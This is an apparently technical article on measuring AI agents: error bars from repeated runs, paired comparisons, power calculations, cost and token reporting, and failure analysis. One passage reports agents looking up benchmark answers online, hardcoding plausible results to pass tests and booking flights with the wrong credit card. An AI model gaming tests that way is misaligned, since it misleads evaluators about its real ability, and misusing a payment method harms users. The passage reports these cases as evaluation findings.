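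Some evaluators set the temperature to zero to make $W$ smaller. Miller advises against it and gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right varies from question to question, spread evenly between 0 and 1. $B$ is then 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes 0 or 1. $W$ falls to 0, but $B$ rises to 1/4. The score from a single run is as uncertain as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces that uncertainty.

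### Which error bar to use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) names two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of tasks, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all the tasks that could have been in it. The right-hand column of the table above applies to benchmark accuracy and the middle column to generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out.

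Wang calls Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals incorrect because they are based only on variation between runs. The intervals are correct as a forecast of how the same agent would score if rerun on the same tasks, but they are too narrow for a claim that one agent is better at command-line work in general. Wang allows that sometimes only the fixed set of tasks matters, as in a driving test whose questions are public or an attempt on a famous open problem, but few agent benchmarks are like that.

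Even the wider error bar covers only tasks like those in the benchmark. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, so the formula can't show how an agent would do on a company's private Java code.

Keller and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tested it on 22 models and three question-and-answer benchmarks, but not on agents. It gave similar accuracy estimates, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, though the method offers some ways to check them.

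### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt different tasks, one may get an easier set. When they attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, and much of the luck of the draw cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the results task by task and calculating the standard error of those differences. With $K$ runs of each agent, it is

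$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{B_1 + B_2 - 2C + (W_1 + W_2)/K}{N}}$$

where the subscripts refer to the two agents and $C$ is the covariance of their success rates across tasks. $C$ is large when the agents find the same tasks hard. The next table applies this to two agents that both have the $B$ and $W$ of the worked example, again in percentage points.

| Runs per agent | Different tasks | Same tasks, correlation 0.5 | Same tasks, correlation 0.9 | These 500 tasks only |
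|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Pairing helps more when runs are repeated, because repetition reduces the random variation between runs that pairing can't remove. With a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the standard error by about a quarter after one run and by more than half after ten.

Wang made such comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when each model has one attempt per task, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of either score alone. Readers can apply this rule of thumb to published scores without any other data. In the worked example, the standard error is 2.1 points, so two single-run scores near 34% have to differ by about 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

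If evaluators publish results for each task, McNemar's test gives an exact check that is almost as easy. It uses only the tasks that only one of the two agents solved. Suppose that on a 500-task benchmark, one agent solves 60 tasks that the other fails, and fails 40 that the other solves. Its lead is 4 percentage points, and the test statistic is $(|60-40|-1)^2/(60+40) = 3.61$, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

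Wang's results also suggest that repeating runs especially helps comparisons. Between similar models, variation from repeated attempts was usually larger than the variation from the choice of tasks that remained after pairing. One example compares two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, both starting from the same model. An unpaired analysis could not separate them, and a paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of the models raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Models with a common starting point fail on much the same tasks, so a comparison of two agents from different companies would probably gain less.

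### How many runs to plan for

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equally good agents and want an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference of that size.

Take the simpler case first, in which only the tasks in the benchmark matter. If one agent's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between two averages of $K$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/K}$. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for $K$ gives

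$$K \geq 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 8.8 runs, so 9 runs of each agent. A difference of 5 points takes 1.4, so 2 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use the same formula and get the same numbers. Their table covers the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiments:

| True difference | $\sigma$ = 0.7 points | $\sigma$ = 1.5 points | $\sigma$ = 1.8 points |
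|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Stricter standards also require more runs. At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point difference takes 14 runs at the 1% significance level, or 15 at the 5% level with 95% power.

The smallest numbers in the table are underestimates because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. An evaluator who runs each agent twice and estimates $\sigma$ from those four scores, using a t-test, would detect a true 5-point difference less than half the time. Estimating $\sigma$ from the results of each task, as Wang recommends, largely solves this problem. The problem also hardly matters with nine runs of each agent.

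The calculation also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this and found a significant departure from normality in only one of 12 configurations, but they note that ten runs are too few to reveal a modest departure.

Many more tasks are needed to show that one agent is better on similar tasks in general. Miller's formula gives the number as

$$N = \frac{2.80^2\left(B_1 + B_2 - 2C + (W_1 + W_2)/K\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

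In the worked example, with nine runs per agent and a correlation of 0.5, detecting a general 2-point difference takes about 2,700 tasks. A correlation of 0.9 reduces this to about 930, which is still nearly twice the size of SWE-bench Verified. With nine runs on its 500 tasks, the smallest general difference that can be reliably detected is 4.7 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.7 points at 0.9. A paper that follows the advice to run each agent nine times can therefore establish that one agent leads by 2 points on the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but usually not that it leads by 2 points at fixing Python bugs in general.

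Official guidance has begun to include this kind of planning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to choose the numbers of test items and trials by weighing statistical power against budget. The document excludes agent evaluations from its scope but states that many of its practices apply to them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers agents. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors with benchmark scores.

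### How much of the variation lies between tasks

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses the balance between $B$ and $W$ as one number:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

It is 1 if the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and 0 if every task is equally hard and success depends only on chance. In the worked example it is 0.50.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) borrowed this measure from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements agree, and applied it to agents. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, a subset of the benchmark. The questions have three levels of difficulty. The last column gives $W$, calculated here from their figures.

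| GAIA level | Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 53 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 86 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 86 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 26 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 26 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4o, especially on Level 3, where its ICC is twice as high. They advise developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. But $W$ on Level 3 is also about twice as high for GPT-5, so its results varied more when it repeated a question. GPT-4o's results varied little because it nearly always failed. Its ICC is low because almost all the questions were too hard for it, so their scores differed little. GPT-5 was clearly steadier only on Level 1.

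The proposed rule would also reject real improvements. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, GPT-5 scored 77% and GPT-4o 64%, but the ICC fell from 0.74 to 0.50. A developer can use the standard error of the 13-point gain to decide whether it is real. The ICC is useful for dividing a budget between tasks and repeats, but it is a poor measure of dependability unless $B$ and $W$ are reported with it.

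Estimates of the ICC also tend to be too high when there are few attempts per task. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula estimates $B$ from the spread of the tasks' average results, and with few attempts much of that spread is due to chance. Subtracting $W/K$ from the estimate of $B$ corrects for this.

Their data also show that repeated runs can do little to narrow the confidence interval on a small benchmark. GPT-5 made 1,664 attempts at the 26 Level 3 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy still runs from 28% to 60%. The paper's text contains a different formula, which divides by the total number of attempts as if each were a new question. Miller had warned against this pooling, which would have given an interval of only 2.4 points either side of the score. The intervals in the paper's results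 match the correct calculation, so the error seems to be confined to the text.

### Related tasks and very small benchmarks

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent. Tasks from the same software project may share code and conventions, so an agent that struggles with one may struggle with the others. The effective number of tasks is then smaller than $N$. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage.

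For clusters of $m$ tasks each, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, called the design effect. Here $\rho$ is another intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, calculated it for 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, treating the 12 projects as clusters, and found a median of only 0.034. Even a small share matters when clusters are large. If the 500 tasks were divided equally, with about 42 per project, the standard error would rise from 2.1 to 3.3 points. The larger figure applies to an agent that will work on other projects. Part of the effect arises because some projects have harder tasks, since $\rho$ fell to 0.012 when Qiu adjusted for difficulty.

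Clusters matter most when evaluators save money by running only part of a benchmark. Qiu simulated evaluations with 40 tasks. When all the tasks came from two projects, the standard deviation of the score was typically 25% higher than with 40 tasks drawn at random, so the score was about as precise as one from 26 randomly drawn tasks. Spreading the 40 tasks over eight projects eliminated the increase.

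The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. It repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, recalculates the score each time and uses the spread of those scores as the error bar. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that review scientific papers. It measured how often an agent made more comments on the weaker of two papers. Each paper appears in many pairs, so the study resampled papers and got an interval of 0.73 to 0.91 around the best agent's 0.83.

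That works with dozens of papers but fails with very few clusters. In Qiu's simulations with two projects, bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because every resample contained the same project. Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from other agents' published results and widens the interval accordingly, which raised coverage to about 94%. Results from as few as three earlier submissions were enough. The method works only if benchmark maintainers publish results for each task.

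Intervals of two standard errors either side of the score are also unreliable on small benchmarks, because they rely on a normal approximation that is poor for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these intervals are usually much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Their finding corrects Miller, who recommends the approximation in general, and Wang, who accepts it above about 100 tasks.

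In SaaS-Bench, several models completed two of the 106 tasks in full. The normal approximation gives them a 95% interval from −0.7% to 4.5%, which includes impossible negative success rates. It would give an agent that solved nothing an interval of zero width, as if its failure were certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is just as easy to calculate, gives 0.5% to 6.6% for two successes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend both Bayesian and frequentist alternatives and provide a small software library for the Bayesian ones.

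### Is one run over many tasks enough?

Some evaluators prefer to spend their money on new tasks rather than on repeating old ones, and they are right to do so when estimating one agent's general ability. If the total number of rollouts is fixed, $W/(NK)$ stays the same however they are divided, while $B/N$ shrinks with every new task. When $B$ equals $W$, 100 tasks attempted four times each give a standard error 65% smaller than 10 tasks attempted 40 times each, and 400 tasks attempted once each would make it even smaller.

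One run over independent tasks is also enough to calculate a valid error bar. The formula $\sqrt{r(1-r)/N}$, where $r$ is the headline score, includes both sources of variance because $B$ and $W$ add up to $r(1-r)$. This is sufficient for judging whether an agent scores nearer 30% or 60%.

The argument fails for small differences because benchmarks have too few tasks. In the worked example, detecting a 2-point difference in general ability with one run per agent would take about 6,600 tasks at a correlation of 0.5. Wang observes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. Once evaluators have used every task, they can gain precision only by repeating tasks.

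A single run also can't separate $B$ from $W$, so nobody can calculate pass^k from it or tell how dependable the agent is.

Finally, luck may not be independent from task to task, for example if the agent keeps notes or the server is overloaded throughout a run. The formula assumes that 500 such results are independent, so its error bar is too narrow. Separate runs, preferably on different days and with the tasks in a different order, can show whether this is happening.

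## Cost, tokens and time alongside accuracy

Evaluators repeat runs to estimate an agent's score more precisely. A developer can also raise the score by building a scaffold that has the agent make several attempts at each task and submit the best one. The extra attempts cost money, and a percentage alone doesn't show that the agent made them.

### How spending more raises a score

Retrying works when the agent has some way to check its answer. When it doesn't, the scaffold can ask the model the same question many times and submit the most common answer. Developers can also let the model reason for longer before it acts. These methods tend to raise accuracy, at least up to a point, without improving the underlying model.

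*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming-contest problems. It solved close to 0% of problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

They suspected that some of the reported progress in coding agents came from the same effect. To find out, they tested three agents with high published scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. LDB debugged its own code, LATS explored alternative solutions, and Reflexion wrote down what had gone wrong before trying again. The team compared them with three simple baselines:

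- Retry called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests in the problem description.
- Warming did the same but gradually raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5.
- Escalation started with a small, cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

The team ran every agent five times and averaged the results. Warming was about as accurate as the best of the complex agents, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Nearly all of the cost came from GPT-4 calls, so these ratios would barely change if its price did. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB built on GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much.

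Many researchers had credited the high scores to planning, reflection and debugging. This experiment left it unclear whether those techniques achieved anything that plain retrying would not. It covered only easy problems that came with example tests, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the techniques might help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

The experiment used HumanEval and GPT-4, which are both long out of date, but its recommendation to publish cost next to accuracy has lasted. The same Princeton group later built a leaderboard around it, and commercial evaluators now publish the cost per task soon after a new model comes out. Academic researchers have been slower to adopt the practice.

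### Counting tokens, money and time

Most of an agent's bill is for tokens, and providers charge different prices for different kinds. Input tokens are the ones the model reads, and output tokens are the ones it writes, including its reasoning. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier request, the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and it charges much less for these cached tokens. Some providers also charge extra for storing text in the cache. *FlowPlan* (2026) therefore counts uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output separately.

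Agents use a great deal of cached input because the model receives the whole conversation again at every step. If the first prompt has $c$ tokens and each step adds $a$ more, the total input over $K$ steps is

$$cK + \frac{aK(K-1)}{2}$$

In a long rollout, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

In this example, a rollout has 50 steps and a first prompt of 10,000 tokens. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. The table uses the prices for Google's Gemini 4 Neon listed in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models.

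| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 108,000 | $3.00 | $0.32 |
| Cached input | 2,842,000 | $0.15 | $0.43 |
| Output | 25,000 | $15.00 | $0.38 |
| Total | 2,975,000 | | $1.13 |

Without the cache, the same rollout would cost about $9.20. Cached input makes up 96% of the tokens but only 38% of the bill, though it is still the largest cost. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, also found that cached input was the largest item in both tokens and money at every stage of real rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

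Readers can't work out the cost of a run from its token total, and a method that saves tokens may not save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. Token totals are also hard to compare because recording tools count cached tokens differently.

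*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted tokens instead. An uncached input token counts as one, and other kinds of token are weighted by their price relative to it. At Gemini 4 Neon's prices, a cached token counts as 0.05 and an output token as 5, so the rollout in the table comes to about 375,000 weighted tokens. This total stays the same if the provider cuts all its prices by a quarter, but changes if it cuts only the price of cached input, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Sol.

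The number of tool calls is easy to record but, like the number of steps, is only a rough guide to cost. Elapsed time matters more to someone waiting for an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* counts only the time the agent is running and leaves out starting the environment and grading. Developers have begun to publish times as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those times come from simulations of latency, whereas measured times also depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

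Costs vary between runs, just as scores do. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each task. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. A few very long runs can dominate the mean, so *FlowPlan* reports both the mean and the median and tests differences in the mean task by task. The median is a better guide to what a typical task costs, but the total bill depends on the mean.

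### What an extra solved task costs

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent X solves 60 at an average cost of $0.50 per task, and agent Y solves 64 at $5.00 per task.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 | 64 |
| Total cost | $50 | $500 |
| Cost per task | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.83 | $7.81 |

Cost per solved task is the total cost divided by the number of successes, so it includes the money spent on failures. Agent Y's figure is about nine times as high, but even that understates what its lead costs. Y solves four more tasks than X for an additional $450, so each extra solved task costs

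$$\frac{500-50}{64-60} = \$112.50$$

A buyer should compare this figure with the value of a solved task. If each failure leaves an engineer with $200 worth of work, agent Y is the better choice despite its higher cost per solved task. If a solved task is worth $20, agent X is better. Choosing by lowest cost per solved task would favour X in both cases.

The $112.50 figure is also very uncertain. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, so a 4-point lead on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. The true lead could be 13 or 14 points, which would lower the cost of an extra solved task to about $33, or Y could be no better than X.

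Agent X could also retry its 40 failures for $20. If it solved four of them, it would match Y's score at a total cost of $70. This assumes there is a way to tell which attempts failed.

Evaluators differ on whether to include failed attempts in the cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) divides all tokens, including those from failed attempts, by the number of solved tasks. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) calculates cost only over successful attempts and reports the cost of failures separately, on the grounds that an average over both describes neither successes nor failures. Someone paying for the agent needs the figure that includes failures, which often use more tokens than successes. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), coding agents averaged 258,700 tokens on solved tasks and 697,700 on unsolved ones. An agent with those averages that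 solved 60 of 100 tasks would use about 724,000 tokens per solved task, nearly three times the figure for successes alone.

### The Pareto frontier

When comparing more than two agents, a chart of accuracy against cost is easier to read than a list of ratios. The Pareto frontier consists of the agents that no other agent beats on both measures. An agent below the frontier is a poor choice on these measures because another agent is more accurate for the same money or cheaper for the same accuracy.

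Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as a line that also covers mixtures of agents. Suppose agent Z solves 61 tasks and costs $3.00 per task. It solves more than X and costs less than Y, so neither is better on both measures. But a buyer who randomly sent 56% of tasks to Y and the rest to X would solve about 62 tasks at about the same cost, so Z is below the line.

The frontier is uncertain because the scores are uncertain. An agent one point below it may be on it after another run, so the chart needs error bars too.

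In November 2026, Artificial Analysis published these figures for three coding agents, each at a high reasoning setting:

| Model | Scaffold | Coding index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

The three are nearly tied on score, but only Neon is on the frontier once costs are included.

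### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Princeton group's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, ICLR 2026) applied this approach to nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, a little under $2 each. The models and prices date from 2025, so the rankings are of little use now, but several patterns are still informative.

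The most expensive entry reached the cost frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks, and on an average benchmark, fewer than a third of the models reached it. On ScienceAgentBench, a data analysis benchmark, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, on seven benchmarks, but a very cheap model can get there while solving few tasks because the team's frontier starts from zero cost and zero accuracy.

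The frontier changed when the team measured tokens instead of money. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks but on the cost frontier for only one. It used tokens efficiently, but each input token cost 12 times as much as one of GPT-5's. A year later, the two frontiers still differed. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were on the cost frontier, but no Meta model was on the output-token frontier.

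The paper's most quoted finding is about reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which is close enough to half that chance could explain it. The abstract overstates this result by saying that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant a limit of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is very little by current standards. The experiment shows that more reasoning didn't reliably help these agents, but not what happens with much larger token limits. Accuracy does still fall at higher effort in isolated cases. For example, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at extra-high effort on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents.

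Costs also varied greatly between combinations of model and scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, though their scores were within two percentage points of each other. The paper attributes the difference in cost to the scaffold, but the two runs also used different models.

Other studies disagree about how much the scaffold affects cost. The HarnessTax project, described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), found that the scaffold affects cost far more than success. Jess Wang (2026), in *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, concluded the opposite from 1,781 published rollouts, in an analysis for a company that sells evaluation software. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since the best pairing of model and scaffold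 in HarnessTax solved 97.8% of its attempts, which left little room for success to vary. Wang's own figures also don't fit the claim that scaffolds barely affect token use, since Kimi K2.5 averaged from 0.33 million to 2.58 million tokens on SWE-bench depending on the scaffold.

Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search the logs for specific kinds of behaviour, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answer online, in the published dataset or in a paper. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Such shortcuts distort both cost and accuracy, because looking up an answer usually costs less than working it out. Some agents in the airline tasks booked flights with the wrong credit card. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed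 browser or a missing file. The team also learned from the search that one customer service scaffold had real benchmark tasks among its worked examples. They discarded those results, but had already paid for the rollouts.

### How limits shape a score

Nearly every agent benchmark stops a rollout that uses too many tokens, takes too many steps or runs for too long. SWE-Agent, an early coding scaffold, had a limit of $4 per task. Artificial Analysis's *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives zero to any attempt that exceeds the time limit. The headline score is therefore the share of tasks an agent solves within a particular budget.

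If agent $i$'s successful rollouts all end when it submits its work, an evaluator can estimate the score under any lower limit $b$ from the logs:

$$S(b) = \frac{\text{number of tasks solved using at most } b}{N}$$

This can change which agent comes first. In the following invented example, agent P works quickly and agent Q is slow but thorough.

| Token limit per task | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
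| 100,000 | 45% | 20% |
| 500,000 | 52% | 50% |
| 2,000,000 | 53% | 66% |

An evaluator who published only the first row would conclude that P is far better, but the last row alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. The calculation needs no new rollouts, but it is only approximate if the agent knows its budget, because an agent that expects to run out of tokens may skip some checks and submit earlier.

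Limits also affect the cost figures, because a rollout uses no more tokens after the harness stops it. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on diagnosing and repairing faults in cloud systems. When the evaluators added unrelated disturbances, an agent named Stratus often ran out of time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it used fewer tokens without having become more efficient.

An agent can also be cheap because it gives up. In Jess Wang's data on customer service for a phone company, GPT-4.1 cost about $0.02 per task in a minimal scaffold and $0.19 in a fuller one. With the minimal scaffold, it made about three model calls per task and succeeded once in 17 attempts. With the fuller one, it succeeded 51% of the time. The costs per success were similar, at $0.35 and $0.38. The published rollouts were ungraded, so the success rates come from an LLM judge.

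Wang found that failed rollouts tended to be shorter than successful ones in customer service, but longer in coding and research. Bai and colleagues saw coding agents repeatedly open and edit the same files in their most expensive rollouts. Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens per task on 100 tasks that every model failed than on the tasks that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was less than half a million.

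Bai and colleagues also ranked each agent's four rollouts of a task by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. A larger budget could still help, because the agents chose how much to spend, and an agent that is stuck keeps spending, so failure causes high cost as well as the reverse. Measuring how much a larger budget would help requires an experiment that varies the spending limit.

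### Prices that change within weeks

One objection to publishing costs is that they quickly go out of date. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports a cost per task of $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out a week after GPT-6 Sol. The price of an existing model can also change, as when OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release.

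A discount can change which model is cheaper. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task on its general index at $6.44 for Gemini 4 Neon and $7.76 for Gemini 4 Carbon at standard prices. Carbon was half price until the end of that month, so customers who could get the discount would have paid about $3.88 per task, less than for Neon.

*AI Agents That Matter* recommends publishing token counts alongside costs, so that anyone can recalculate the costs at current prices. The counts have to be separate for each kind of token, since prices differ by a factor of up to 100. The report should also give the date and state whether it uses standard or discounted prices.

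Token counts can't fully replace monetary cost. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks but cost 2.5 times as much per token, so the total cost was about the same. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens represents different amounts of text for different companies' models.

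Token use and cost both depend on the version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports a cost of $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1 of the firm's general index. An article from the end of September 2026 reports $3.26 for the same model. Between the two, the firm added long office projects and questions about large collections of documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which probably explains most of the increase.

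Even an up-to-date cost figure may not match what a user pays. Artificial Analysis combines each agent's token counts with recent measurements of how often the provider's cache works, so its costs are partly estimates. It also assumes that users pay per token, while many people pay for coding agents by subscription.

The benchmark may also use the model differently from how users would, which can change the cost. NovelQA tests models on novels and asks all the questions about a book at once, so the model has to read the book only once. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with a system that retrieves only the relevant passages. Retrieval cost half as much under the benchmark's conditions, but less than a twentieth as much when users asked their questions one at a time.

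Cost per task also usually excludes the cost of setting up the agent. Ming and colleagues had agents turn repeated computer tasks into programs that were very cheap to run. Creating a program paid for itself after roughly 2 to 16 uses, but 9 of 20 attempts produced no working program, and failed attempts could cost several times as much as successful ones. The cost per use looks very low if the evaluator leaves out the failed attempts.

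### When the question is what agents can do at all

Some evaluators don't care what an agent costs. A researcher may want to know whether any agent can solve a problem, and in a safety assessment a dangerous ability matters even if using it is expensive. Prices may also fall soon enough to make today's cost irrelevant.

Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this argument. They consider money a poor measure for scientific comparisons of models, because prices fall over time and large companies can charge less for the same computation. They suggest controlling for the computing power used in training instead. But they object when companies use such measures to persuade buyers. Mistral promoted one of its models with a chart that replaced cost with active parameters, the parameters a model uses for each token. On that chart, Mistral's older Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama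 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

Even pure capability research needs to report spending. AlphaCode's score could be close to 0%, 15% or 30% depending on the number of retries, so its score means little without that number. Researchers who report a gain from a new technique also have to show that spending the same money on retries would not have produced it.

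Cost also limits which evaluations are run. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. A missing leaderboard entry may therefore reflect the evaluator's budget rather than the model's ability.

Testing an agent at several budgets is more informative than testing it at one. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does something similar on its internal benchmark. According to Epoch AI, Cursor tests each model at several levels of reasoning effort and publishes the score at each level with the average cost, tokens and number of steps.

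## Error analysis: why agents fail and whether their successes are real

Testing an agent at several budgets shows whether a larger budget would help, but not why the agent fails the remaining tasks. The agent may lack knowledge or have misread an error message, or its answer may be right and the answer key wrong. These problems need different remedies, and an evaluator has to read the logs to tell them apart. The logs also show how an agent passed, which matters if it found the answer online instead of solving the task.

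Published error analysis varies widely in rigour. Many papers print one or two logs of interesting failures, which can show that a problem exists but not that it is common. A failure breakdown sorts the failed rollouts, or a random sample of them, into named categories and gives a count for each. Systematic log analysis also examines the successes and checks the labels against human judgement before anyone draws conclusions from them.

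### Counting the causes of failure

AgentBench (Liu et al., 2023) was among the first benchmarks to test language models as agents in several kinds of environment, and models with strong scores on single-turn tests struggled with it, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026). AgentBench also included an early failure breakdown, which recorded whether each rollout ended because the agent finished, exceeded the model's context limit, broke the required output format, chose an invalid action or ran out of steps. Running out of steps was the main reason for unfinished rollouts.

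Software can assign these categories, and there is little room to dispute them. But they describe how a rollout ended, not what went wrong. An agent that runs out of steps may have been one command from the solution or repeating the same mistake since step 5.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of 1,184 failed rollouts on Terminal-Bench. The rollouts came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds. For each one, annotators found the decisive error, the mistake that determined the failure, and classified what triggered it.

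| Trigger of the decisive error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a sound approach but executing it badly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| Carrying on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
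| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

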